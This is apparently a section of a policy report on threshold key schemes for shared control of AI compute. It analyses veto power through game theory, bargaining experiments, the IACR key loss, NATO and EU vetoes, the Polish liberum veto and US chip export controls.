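Keyholders can block a use without meaning to. In October 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a learned society for cryptographers, began electing directors and officers through Helios, an online voting system that encrypts each ballot. According to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, voting closed on November 16, and three trustees then had to combine their keys to decrypt the result. Two provided their keys, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his, and the IACR had to cancel the election.

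The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes or determine the result. heise online's *WTF* remarks that these specialists evidently considered collusion a much bigger risk than locking themselves out. But the software gave them little choice. Security Cryptography Whatever's podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) explains that Helios had no option for decrypting with only some of the trustees' keys, although other developers had made modified versions that did.

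The association scheduled a new election for November 21 to December 20, with the same candidates and electoral roll. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla took over. The association also announced written procedures for handling keys and a new threshold of two out of three.

The new rule lets two trustees collude to read the votes secretly, which the old rule was designed to prevent. Under three of three, secretly reading the votes took three trustees and blocking the count took one. Under two of three, each takes two. The two numbers add up to four under either rule, so making it harder to block the count makes collusion easier. If each trustee had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt and a 10% chance of losing a key, the change would reduce the chance of a lockout from 27% to 2.8% and raise the chance of successful collusion from 0.1% to 2.8%. A three-of-five rule, used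 as an example in *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026), would bring both chances down from 2.8% to 0.86%.

Keeler and Smyth also describe how trustees can create their keys jointly, so that nobody ever has the complete secret. Shared control of compute would need a similar precaution at setup. If a single manufacturer generated all the keys and kept copies, it could authorise anything alone, whatever the official threshold.

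No one has suggested that Yung lost his key deliberately. But a keyholder who wanted to block a use could claim to have lost a key, and outsiders might find it hard to disprove. A real loss is in one way worse than an extortionate demand, because no concession will bring the key back. The cryptologists could repeat their vote, but an urgent compute job might not leave time to start again.

### How much is one keyholder's refusal worth?

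Game theorists call a veto holder, someone whose agreement is required, a "veto player". They have two main ways to work out what that position is worth.

*Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (Bachrach, Meir and colleagues, 2012) defines the core as all the ways of dividing a gain that leave no group able to do better by breaking away. Suppose an owner without a key needs five of seven signatures for a job worth 100. The owner and any five keyholders could produce the whole 100, so together they will accept nothing less, and the other two keyholders get nothing. The same reasoning applies to every pair of keyholders, so in the core the owner keeps everything, because any keyholder who asks for money can be replaced. If all seven must sign, no keyholder can be replaced, and every division of the 100 is in the core, including one that gives 99 to a single keyholder.

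The other is the Shapley value, which Hart and Moore used to divide the gains from shared assets. It gives the owner 37.5 under a five-of-seven rule and 12.5 under unanimity. The results differ because the core assumes that the owner can freely play the keyholders off against each other, while the Shapley value averages over every order in which the parties might join. Actual bargaining would probably end somewhere between the two. If three keyholders agreed to bargain as one, they would be indispensable again, because the owner could no longer replace them.

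Unreliable keyholders also give the others some leverage. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in simple games, making the players less reliable can only enlarge the core. Suppose each of the seven keyholders independently has a 90% chance of being available to sign. At least five will be available 97.4% of the time. If the owner dropped one, at least five of the remaining six would be available only 88.6% of the time. The seventh keyholder is therefore worth up to 8.9% of what the owner gains from getting enough signatures, even though the rule requires only five.

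*A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System* (Shapley and Shubik, 1954) applied the same idea to voting. In its model, committee members join a coalition one at a time, in random order, until it has enough votes to pass a proposal. The last member to join is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

The United Nations Security Council shows how much a veto adds. It has five permanent and ten elected members, and a resolution needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members. (In practice a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, which the calculation ignores.) An elected member is pivotal only as the ninth to join, after all five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three, and the share of orders that fit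 is

84 × 8! × 6! / 15! ≈ 0.0019

where 8! means 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1. The ten elected members together have less than 2% of the total, and each permanent member has about 0.196, or 105 times as much as an elected one.

Adding members without a veto does little to change this. Gonit Sora's *Is it me, or is "Veto" starting to sound really good* compares the Council before and after 1965, when it grew from six elected members to ten. The elected members' combined share of voting power rose from 1.3% to 1.86%, but each member's share fell. Requiring two permanent members to block a resolution, instead of one, would have a larger effect. The ratio of a permanent member's voting power to an elected member's would drop from 105 to about 11.

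Weighted voting can create vetoes that no rule spells out. Wolfram's *Power Voting Systems Like the United Nations Security Council* shows that the Council's rule is equivalent to giving each permanent member seven votes and each elected member one, and requiring 39 to pass a resolution. Without one permanent member, the other fourteen have only 38 votes, so any permanent member can block a resolution. Founders who allotted votes by each country's share of the chips could easily create a veto this way without noticing.

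How much more power a permanent member of the UN Security Council has than an elected one depends heavily on the index used. *Measuring Concentration of Power in Approval Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) puts the ratio at roughly 100 on the Shapley–Shubik index, 10 on the Banzhaf index and 2.5 on the Deegan–Packel index. The Banzhaf index counts the winning coalitions that would fail if a given member left. All 848 winning coalitions would fail without a given permanent member, but only 84 would fail without a given elected member. The Deegan–Packel index considers only winning coalitions with no members to spare. Each of these contains all five permanent members and four of the ten elected ones, so a permanent member belongs to 2.5 times as many as an elected member does.

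None of the three is a good guide to hostage-taking when all keyholders have equal votes. The Shapley–Shubik index, for example, measures only how power is divided among keyholders, so it gives each of seven keyholders one seventh of the power whether the rule is four of seven or unanimity. A more useful figure is the chance that one keyholder's refusal blocks a legitimate use that their signature would have allowed. If each of the other six independently signs 90% of the time, that chance is 1.5% under four of seven, 9.8% under five of seven, 35% under six of seven and 53% under unanimity.

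### How large should the majority be?

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argue that the best voting rule minimizes the sum of the harm a person expects from decisions others make against their interests and the time and effort needed to reach a decision. The expected harm falls as a rule requires more people to agree, and reaches zero at unanimity, when anyone facing harm can refuse. The time and effort rise steeply near unanimity, because the last few people needed can demand something in return for agreeing. Buchanan and Tullock saw nothing special about a simple majority, and thought the decisions with the greatest potential for harm should need the most consent.

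With shared keys, the trade-off is mainly between the danger of a power grab and the harm from hold-ups and freezes. Using the figures for seven independent keyholders, and assuming that requests for grabs and legitimate requests are equally common, requiring five signatures instead of four would be worthwhile if a successful grab did more than 9 times as much harm as a blocked legitimate use. A grab would have to do more than 729 times as much harm to justify moving from five signatures to six, and more than 59,049 times as much to justify moving from six to seven.

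Power grabs would presumably be much rarer than legitimate requests. If one request in a thousand were an attempted grab, a grab would have to be about 9,000 times as harmful as blocking a legitimate use to justify requiring five of seven signatures, and about 728,000 times as harmful to justify requiring six. Someone who judged it 10,000 times as harmful would choose five.

Correlated keyholders change that choice. If the keyholders in the host country fall together and the foreign keyholders refuse together, as in the second table, the same person should choose six of seven. Requiring five signatures is then justified at a harm ratio of about 940, six at about 1,800 and seven at about 97,000. Founders could therefore guess exactly how bad a coup would be and still get the threshold badly wrong if they misjudged how closely their keyholders were connected.

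Philippe Aghion, Alberto Alesina and Francesco Trebbi studied a similar choice in *Endogenous Political Institutions* (2004), asking how large a minority a society should require to block its leader's policies. If blocking is too hard, a leader can exploit the people who didn't vote for them, but if it is too easy, useful reforms fail. The blocking minority should be smaller where an unchecked leader could do more damage, and larger where society stands to gain more from reform. With seven keyholders, requiring five to approve lets any three (43%) block a decision, while requiring six lets any two (29%) block it.

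Both theories work best if people choose the rule before they know which side of it they will be on. Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi point out that the people who write constitutions often do know, and that a group confident of holding power will prefer weaker checks. The founders of a key scheme would know who owned the data centres. The host would have reason to exaggerate the danger of obstruction to get a low threshold, and its allies would have reason to exaggerate the danger of a coup to get a veto each.

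## How have people and states used vetoes when they had them?

If every founder of a key scheme argues for the threshold that suits them, some keyholders may end up with a veto. Under Nash's formula, a single veto holder gets half of the value its consent adds, and under other models it gets more. Economists have tested these predictions by giving students a veto over small sums of money. States have used vetoes over alliances, budgets and laws, where the stakes are closer to those of frontier compute but the motives are much harder to establish.

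### One veto in a committee of three

In theory, a veto holder can capture nearly all the gain from an agreement. Winter (1994), in *Voting And Vetoing*, models a committee that bargains over a gain and finds that members without a veto earn nothing. They cannot reach an agreement without the veto holder, who needs only some of them and can wait until one accepts almost nothing.

*Veto power in committees* (Kagel, Sung and Winter, 2010) tested a version of this with committees of three. In each round, one member proposed how to divide a pot of money, and the proposal passed if the veto holder and at least one other member accepted it. If it failed, the pot shrank and another round began. According to *Dissertation abstract* (2007), which covers the same experiment, the pot shrank by 5% after each failure when delay mattered little and by 50% when the decision was urgent.

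If the pot shrinks by 5% after each failed round, theory predicts that the veto holder gets 92% of it when proposing and 80% when responding to someone else's proposal. A member without a veto can expect only about 8% from another round, so an offer of that size is enough to win their vote. The veto holder can expect 84% of the slightly smaller pot, so they refuse anything below 80% of the current one. If the pot halves after each failed round, the veto holder is predicted to get 86% when proposing but only 21% when responding, because refusing an offer would mean losing half the pot.

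The students did not push nearly that far. *Gaining Power through Enlargement* (Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton, 2009) cites results for inexperienced players facing the 5% loss, taken from a 2007 draft paper on the experiment. Even in deals that left the third member with nothing, veto holders got 62% when proposing and 52% when responding.

Drouvelis and colleagues also ran their own version with 48 students at the University of Nottingham. Each group of three divided 120 points. The pot did not shrink, but a group got nothing if it went 20 rounds without agreement. In theory, the veto holder should have taken 118 points in either role.

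| Experiment | Veto holder's role | Predicted share | Share in deals that left one member out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kagel and colleagues, 5% loss | Proposing | 92% | 62% |
| Kagel and colleagues, 5% loss | Responding | 80% | 52% |
| Drouvelis and colleagues | Proposing | 98% | 67% |
| Drouvelis and colleagues | Responding | 98% | 61% |

The Nottingham veto holders took more with practice. In the last four of ten games, their average in such deals rose to 83 points when they proposed and 79 when they responded, about two-thirds of the pot. A keyholder who reviews many jobs would get much more practice than they did.

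Kagel and colleagues also found that committees with a veto holder took longer to decide, and that members without a veto were much more willing to compromise. A veto was considerably stronger when its holder could also make proposals, so *Dissertation abstract* suggests limiting veto holders' right to propose, for example by not letting them chair the committee. In a key scheme, the host would normally submit the jobs and the keyholders would only respond. That should help the host, but an ally could still send a list of demands with its refusal.

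Another treatment at Nottingham removed the veto without taking any votes away. The strong player had three votes, the other two had two each, and a proposal needed five. Drouvelis and colleagues added a fourth player with one vote and kept the requirement at five, so the other three could pass a proposal without the strong player. The strong player's predicted earnings fell from 118 points to about 45, and average earnings in the four-player game were fairly close to the predictions. Subjects seem to have understood the effect of losing a veto better than how much they could earn by having one.

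### When everyone has a veto

Buchanan and Tullock argued that unanimity encourages people to hold out for more. But someone who knows that a single refusal will defeat a proposal might be more reluctant to refuse. Miller and Vanberg tested this in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* with 48 students at Oxford, who divided £20 in groups of three. Half played under majority rule and half under unanimity. The pot shrank by 10% after each failed round.

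Theory predicts that the first proposal should pass under both majority rule and unanimity. Under majority rule, the proposer should keep about 70%, give 30% to one other player and nothing to the third. Under unanimity, the proposer should keep about 40% and give each of the others 30%, which is what they could expect from another round.

In the experiment, 87% of first-round proposals passed under majority rule and 70% under unanimity. Part of the gap arises because unanimity requires three people to agree instead of two. But individual responders were also tougher under unanimity. When an offer matched the amount they should accept in theory, 64% rejected it, compared with 48% under majority rule. When offers were higher, about 90% accepted under either rule.

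Miller and Vanberg suggest that people refuse offers more readily under unanimity because nobody can leave them out of the next deal. Holding out earned them very little. In the 22 cases that Miller and Vanberg could follow into a second round, rejected offers averaged 28% of the pot and the next offers averaged 32%. Because the pot had shrunk from £20 to £18, the average offer rose only from £5.60 to £5.76.

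Unanimity did protect players. Almost every proposal under unanimity gave all three players at least 30%, while more than three-quarters of proposals in the later games under majority rule gave somebody nothing. A keyholder without a veto might reasonably fear getting nothing from a host that can get its five signatures from other keyholders.

Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both majority and unanimity rule. Unanimity caused extra delay in small and large groups, but contrary to their expectation, the extra delay was no worse in large ones. This gives only limited support to Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem, in which unanimous agreement becomes almost impossible as a group grows.

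In all these experiments, delay is pure waste, which makes them a poor model of a decision about a dangerous training run. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2020), the size of the pot varied unpredictably, so a committee could gain by waiting for a larger one. Committees that needed unanimity did at least as well as those under majority rule, and much better when agreeing too early meant giving up a lot. Unjustified delays were rare. If keyholders are likely to learn something important about a model's safety by waiting a month, a rule that slows them down has an advantage.

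### When the bargaining never ends

A keyholder whose consent must be renewed can use each renewal to demand more. Nunnari (2021), in *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, studied repeated bargaining with 96 students at the University of California San Diego. In each round, committees of three divided 60 tokens, worth $2. A new division needed the votes of the veto holder and one other member. If the proposal failed, everyone received the same as in the previous round.

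Nunnari's theory predicts that the veto holder gradually takes everything. Suppose three members start with 20 tokens each. The veto holder offers one colleague 25, keeps 35 and leaves the other with nothing. In a later round, the veto holder can offer the excluded member 5 and keep 55. Each deal makes one colleague better off for the moment but leaves both weaker in the next negotiation. More patient colleagues anticipate this and demand more tokens for their agreement, which slows the process but doesn't stop it.

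Nunnari varied the players' patience by changing the chance of another round, which was decided by rolling a die. The chance was one in two in some sessions and three in four in others. The veto holder's share rose over time in both, but more slowly when the chance was three in four. In those more patient committees, veto holders who proposed a change asked on average to take 15 tokens from the richer colleague, give 7 to the poorer one and keep 8.

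Veto holders who got at least two-thirds of the tokens almost always got at least two-thirds in the next division too (98% of cases in patient committees and 97% in impatient ones). But many committees never reached that point before the game ended, and only 36% of divisions in patient committees and 43% in impatient ones gave the veto holder that much. Contrary to the theory, roughly equal divisions often survived, with 80% lasting into the next round in patient committees and 55% in impatient ones.

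Nunnari also proves that, within a broad class of equilibria, a veto holder with no right to propose keeps its original share but gains nothing more. Letting it propose less often only slows its gains. These results support writing the terms of consent for shared keys into the founding agreement and giving keyholders no regular occasion to reopen them.

### Turkey, Sweden and the fighter jets

Sweden and Finland applied to join NATO on May 18, 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All 30 members had to agree. Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, objected that both countries sheltered members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group that Turkey, the European Union and the United States list as terrorist. He also complained that they had restricted arms sales to Turkey since its 2019 offensive in northern Syria.

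On June 28, 2022, Turkey, Sweden and Finland signed a memorandum in Madrid. Sweden and Finland promised to deal quickly with Turkish extradition requests, to withhold support from Kurdish groups in Syria that Turkey links to the PKK, and to have no arms embargo against Turkey. In return, Turkey let NATO invite them to join, but it still had a second veto because its parliament had to ratify their membership.

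By the end of September, 28 members had ratified and only Turkey and Hungary had not. Sweden allowed arms exports to Turkey again, amended its constitution and passed a tougher terrorism law. Turkey wanted more extraditions, but Swedish courts blocked some and the government could not overrule them. Relations worsened in January 2023, when a far-right activist burned a Quran outside the Turkish embassy in Stockholm. Turkey then approved Finland but not Sweden, and Finland joined in April.

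At NATO's summit in Vilnius in July 2023, Erdoğan widened his demands by publicly tying Sweden's entry to Turkey's stalled application to join the European Union. Within hours, he agreed to send the ratification to parliament. Sweden promised to support closer ties between Turkey and the EU. The next day, the White House said it would move ahead with selling F-16 fighter jets to Turkey, in consultation with Congress.

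Turkey had asked to buy F-16s from the United States in October 2021, before Sweden applied to NATO, and senior members of Congress had been holding up the sale. In February 2023, 29 senators wrote that Congress could not consider it until Turkey ratified NATO membership for both Sweden and Finland. That December, Erdoğan said openly that progress on the jets would help Sweden's case in the Turkish parliament. The parliament approved Sweden's membership on January 23, 2024. Three days later, after the ratification papers reached Washington, the State Department approved a sale worth up to $23 billion for 40 new jets and upgrades to 79 older ones.

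The Madrid promises are in writing, and both Erdoğan and the senators publicly linked Sweden's membership to the jets. No published agreement exchanges one for the other, so a bargain between the US and Turkish governments is an inference, though the timing strongly supports it. While Turkey was using its consent to get the F-16s, Congress was also holding them up to get that consent.

Turkey's security complaint had substance. The PKK had fought the Turkish state for decades, and an alliance member can fairly ask a future ally not to tolerate the group's fundraising. But Turkey's demands grew to include matters unrelated to Sweden's conduct, which suggests that a sincere refusal had become at least partly a hold-up. The jets were worth less to Turkey than the headline figure, since it later dropped the upgrades and cut the planned purchase to about $7 billion.

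Hungary was the last NATO member to ratify Sweden's accession, on February 26, 2024, a few days after agreeing to buy four more Swedish fighter jets. Sweden joined on March 7, almost 22 months after applying.

### Hungary and the money for Ukraine

All 27 EU members must agree to sanctions, each step in admitting a new member, and changes to the EU's long-term budget. Hungary, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, repeatedly used these vetoes against support for Ukraine while the EU was withholding billions of euros from Hungary over corruption and the independence of its courts.

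Before a summit in December 2023, Orbán threatened to block both membership talks with Ukraine and a €50 billion aid package. On December 13, the European Commission, the EU's executive, unblocked Hungary's access to about €10.2 billion. The next day, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks, so the decision passed without Hungary voting for it. Later that night, Orbán vetoed the €50 billion.

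The Commission said it released the money because Hungary had passed the required judicial reforms. Many members of the European Parliament saw the release as payment for Orbán's cooperation, and the Parliament sued the Commission over the decision in March 2024. The reforms, the release and the sequence of events are on record, but there is no record of an agreement to trade the money for his cooperation. There is better evidence linking the aid package to the rest of Hungary's frozen funds. One of Orbán's senior advisers said before the summit that the two issues became connected if Ukraine's aid came out of the EU budget, and Orbán said afterwards that the veto was a chance to get all the frozen funds.

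The other EU members prepared to raise the aid money without Hungary, and some discussed suspending its voting rights. Orbán gave way on February 1, 2024, in return for a yearly debate about the package and a possible review after two years. The veto delayed the aid by seven weeks, but the agreement released no further money to Hungary.

A state can keep using its veto after its original complaint has been addressed, as Hungary did in a separate dispute. In 2023 it began blocking an EU fund that repays members for weapons they send to Ukraine, complaining that Ukraine had listed the Hungarian bank OTP as a sponsor of the war. Ukraine suspended the listing, but Hungary kept up the block, and by 2024 more than €6 billion was stuck. Other members got around part of the block by sending Ukraine the profits on frozen Russian assets. They argued that Hungary had no say in spending those profits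 because it had abstained when the EU decided to set them aside.

The EU sanctions that froze Russian assets needed unanimous renewal every six months. In January 2025, Hungary delayed a renewal until the European Commission gave it assurances about its energy supply. The EU removed this leverage in December 2025 by using emergency economic powers, which need only a qualified majority, to keep about €210 billion of those assets frozen without regular renewals.

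Later that month, EU leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion and exempted Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost. One part of the legal package still required unanimity, and in February 2026 Hungary blocked it, demanding that Russian oil flow again through the Druzhba pipeline across Ukraine. Ukraine blamed the stoppage on a Russian attack, while Hungary accused Ukraine of prolonging it on purpose.

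Orbán lost the election of April 12, 2026, to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Oil deliveries resumed later that month, Hungary dropped its objection, and the EU approved the loan. The election and the resumption of oil deliveries came so close together that it's hard to say which ended the dispute. Magyar had campaigned on repairing relations with the EU, but he also opposed rushing Ukraine into membership and promised a referendum on it. The unanimity rules stayed in place after the change of government, so a later Hungarian leader could use them the same way.

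Orbán's stated reasons were that more money and weapons would prolong a war Ukraine could not win, that Hungarian taxpayers should not pay for it, and that Ukraine mistreated its Hungarian minority. By that account, much of his obstruction was principled. In this report's terms, the fight over the aid package looks mostly like a hold-up, since Orbán named a price. Hungary's resistance to Ukrainian membership looks more like a freeze, because no offer of money settled it for long.

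### The deputy who could stop a parliament

Under the liberum veto, any single member of the Polish–Lithuanian parliament could block all the laws of a session. The parliament treated those laws as one package, so an objection at the end voided everything its members had agreed in the previous six weeks. In 1652 a deputy, Władysław Siciński, objected to extending a session past its legal limit and left. The other members decided that his objection was valid, and all the session's laws lapsed.

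Siciński had a legal argument, because the limit was real. Contemporaries suspected that he was acting for Janusz Radziwiłł, a Lithuanian magnate in conflict with the king. This is plausible, but the evidence is mainly their connection, and no surviving order proves it.

Defenders of the liberum veto in the Polish-Lithuanian parliament valued it for much the same reason that people now propose shared keys for AI compute. They feared that a king would bribe or frighten a majority into giving up the nobility's liberties, and the veto let a single honest deputy prevent this. But a dishonest deputy could use it to block any other measure. About 150 parliaments met between 1573 and 1763, and roughly a third passed no laws, some because of a veto and others because obstruction used up the time. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only the parliament of 1736 passed any laws.

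Foreign states took advantage of the Polish veto. Prussia, Russia, France and Austria all paid Polish politicians at various times, and anyone who wanted to stop a tax or a larger army had to bribe only one deputy out of more than 150. Bargaining with the deputy was largely futile because, although he might be holding out for money, whoever bribed him wanted deadlock. No concession from the Polish king could have been worth as much to Prussia or Russia as a weak neighbour.

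Historians often cannot show that a foreign payment caused a particular veto, because patrons and local instructions also influenced deputies. They have much better evidence that Poland's neighbours wanted to keep the veto. Russia and Prussia agreed by treaty in 1764 to prevent changes to the Polish constitution. In 1767 the Russian ambassador had four leading opponents arrested and deported. The parliament then passed laws, guaranteed by Russia, that preserved the veto for major matters of state.

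Poles had a way to override a single deputy's veto. Nobles could form a confederation, a temporary league whose parliament decided by majority, and reformers used this to pass laws in 1764. In 1773 Russia, Prussia and Austria wanted the parliament to ratify their seizure of about a third of the country's territory. Supporters of the three powers formed a confederation so that no single deputy could block ratification. The procedure that had let reformers get around bribed deputies now kept honest deputies from vetoing the loss of territory.

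Poland-Lithuania's confederated parliament abolished the liberum veto in the constitution of May 3, 1791. Russia invaded the following year, and by 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided what remained of the country.

### What carries over to keys on chips

The laboratory evidence gives fairly good reason to expect that hold-ups will occur and that veto holders will settle for less than they could get. How much less is uncertain, because the students bargained anonymously over a few pounds or dollars and faced no political consequences for giving in. Larger sums might make people more willing to accept a poor offer. But a president who pays an ally for a signature has to defend the payment in public, which could make poor offers harder to accept.

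We can learn almost nothing about freezes from the experiments, because in most of them endless deadlock would have left everyone with little or nothing. Nunnari's students could sometimes do better by blocking a deal, which left the previous division in place, but only because they kept tokens of their own that the deal would have taken. An ally whose AI companies are a year behind gains from the stoppage itself, so it resembles Prussia paying for a veto more than a student holding out for 32% of the pot. The experiments also left out the danger that keys exist to prevent, because the worst a majority could do to a student was leave them without money.

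States bargain over many issues at once, which can help settle a dispute over a veto. The United States could offer Turkey F-16s when Sweden had run out of concessions, and frozen funds gave the EU some leverage over Hungary. But linking issues also let the demands spread beyond the original dispute. Two allied governments with keys would bring tariffs and arms deals into their bargaining. A court-appointed trustee has no tariffs or arms deals to trade, so the danger from linked demands depends a good deal on what kind of body holds the key.

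The three cases also make vetoes seem to cause trouble more often than they do, because historians and journalists pay attention to the ones that do. Twenty-eight of NATO's 30 members ratified Sweden's entry within about three months and asked for little or nothing. The two that held out were 7% of the members, not far from the 10% chance of obstruction assumed earlier for each keyholder, although one case can't establish a rate.

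The main difference between a veto over compute and one over EU money is that the compute veto can be harder to bypass. The other 26 EU governments could raise a loan without Hungary, and the credible prospect that they would helped end Orbán's veto in 2024. Sweden had no comparable way to join NATO without Turkey's approval. The owner of a chip that won't start because a required signature is missing is in Sweden's position, unless the designers built in another way to start it.

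Delay would also do more damage with AI compute. Sweden's membership was worth about as much in 2024 as it would have been in 2022, and perhaps more. In the earlier example of a cluster that earns its 100 evenly over four years, the owner would lose about 46 from a 22-month wait and about 3 from Hungary's seven-week delay.

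## Has control over chips, cloud services or models already been used as leverage?

Even without keys, several governments and companies control things AI developers can't easily do without, such as chips, refined metals and cloud accounts. Since 2022 they have repeatedly withheld these or threatened to.

### Hubs and chokepoints

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, argue that large networks tend to grow around a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information from whatever passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, and can cut other countries off, which they call the chokepoint effect. Many political scientists had instead expected globalisation to make countries depend on each other roughly equally, so that none could gain much by cutting another off.

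One of their two main examples is SWIFT, a Belgium-based messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union, with strong American encouragement, made SWIFT disconnect Iranian banks, which regained access only after Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme.

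A state also needs laws and agencies that can give orders to whoever runs the hub. Farrell and Newman found that the United States could watch internet traffic but had no domestic institutions for making companies cut another country off. It is much better equipped to cut off chip supplies, because American export law covers advanced chips made abroad with US technology. The Commerce Department can therefore tell TSMC in Taiwan whom it may not supply.

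*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as exploiting a position in a network "to gain a bargaining advantage". This definition describes a hold-up, though a chokepoint works just as well for a freeze. The theory explains who can cut others off, but we have to infer their purpose from what they say and what they accept in return for stopping.

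### Why a key gives more leverage than a delivery

A supplier can refuse future deliveries, but the chips it has already sold keep running. The cluster in the earlier example costs 60 to build and yields 100. If a supplier refuses to sell the chips, the buyer keeps the 60 and loses only the profit of 40. If the supplier loses nothing by refusing, Nash's formula would give it half of that profit, or 20, on top of the normal price. A veto holder who can stop the finished cluster threatens the whole 100, so the same formula would give it 50.

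In practice, a keyholder who can lock chips already in use has more leverage than a supplier who can only refuse to sell new ones. The supplier loses a sale by refusing, while the keyholder loses almost nothing. A buyer can also look for another manufacturer, run its old chips for longer or stockpile before a ban takes effect, but a locked chip stops working at once. A cloud company is closer to a keyholder because it can suspend an account in minutes, although a customer with copies of its data can move elsewhere.

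In 2026, American officials ran into the limits of a supplier's control over chips it has already delivered. On May 31 they restated that overseas units of Chinese companies need a licence to receive advanced AI chips, a requirement that dates from November 2023, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But the same guidance, as quoted by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), let data centres go on using the chips they already had "until further notice". Ordering them to stop would have meant relying on inspectors and courts in other countries. If the chips needed a signature made with a key to keep running, the keyholder could stop them by withholding it.

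### American chip controls

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, saying that China could use them for weapons, surveillance and military planning. A month earlier, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. From the start, the controls were both a security measure to keep chips from China's military and a freeze to hold back its whole industry. Almost any frontier model has military uses, so the two aims seldom called for different rules.

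In 2025 the US also used the controls to bargain. In April the Trump administration required a licence to sell China Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier rules. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said this was part of a deal over Chinese magnets. The next month Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from those sales.

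The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security then eased the policy on a better chip, the H200, in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). From January 15, officials would judge each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The US raised tariffs on chips of the same class at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). President Trump had already said the government would take 25% of H200 sales.

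It is hard to see how a payment makes a dangerous export safer, so this looks more like a hold-up than a security measure. The best counterargument is that selling to China keeps its developers dependent on American technology. Either way, in under four years the United States had used the same legal power to protect security, slow a competitor, obtain magnets and raise money.

Meanwhile, Chinese companies could rent access to American chips they weren't allowed to buy, for example by training a model in a Malaysian data centre. On November 16, 2026, the bureau issued a rule against this, which took effect three days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies with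 headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach.

This rule comes closer than the earlier ones to a keyholder's power because it also covers chips already installed. An owner who starts serving Chinese customers above the limit needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). But the threat is still mainly a supplier's, because an operator beyond the reach of American courts could ignore the deadline, keep its chips running and lose only future deliveries. To deter that,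 the bureau warns that countries tolerating evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip licensing.

The bureau's reason for the rule is that China could use rented compute to train models that help with weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, which suggests the bureau was trying to target dangerous uses. China can't end the rule by making a particular concession, so it doesn't appear to be a hold-up. It is a security measure that also works as a freeze on Chinese frontier training, and which description seems fairer depends on how much of that training one considers a threat.

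### A letter to 35 countries

In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft US State Department letter to the 35 countries that had signed an American "AI Opportunity Statement" in June. The letter concerned Pax Silica, a non-binding American initiative to secure supplies of AI models, chips and critical minerals. *Pax Silica* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the letter's central line, "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." According to the text in The Jerusalem Post, membership "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. The draft does not mention China, but China had founded a rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July.

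The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish when the State Department meant to send it or whether officials would change it first. As of early December, there is no public report that they sent it.

Only Kazakhstan was in both groups. Stanciuc reports in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (2026) that an American official argued a country can't credibly be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining a Chinese initiative to advance a competing one. That argument is reasonable where members share export controls or sensitive technology, but weaker for the 35 addressees as a whole, since signing the June statement had committed them to little more than a "shared vision". If the State Department did send the letter, it would be a mild hold-up, because it would make access to joint AI projects conditional on refusing to join China's body.

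The United States has stronger ways to pressure Kazakhstan than a letter. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* points out that both of the country's national supercomputers run on Nvidia H200s, and that the first opened late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Kazakhstan now plans a $10 billion data centre with 100,000 AI chips. Even so, it still belonged to both groups in late October. It has minerals that both sides want, and the letter had not been sent.

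### Rare earths and Nexperia

China also has leverage because it refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking machines. On April 4, 2025, two days after Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and the magnets that contain them. It said these materials had military uses and the controls protected national security. Within two months, its magnet exports had fallen by about three-quarters, and Ford and Suzuki had paused some production. After talks in London in June, China resumed approvals and the United States lifted its recent restrictions on chip-design software.

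On October 9 China went much further, announcing that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export products in which certain Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would review each request connected with advanced chips individually. The requirement closely resembled the American rules on foreign-made chips. China's announcement came ten days after the United States extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

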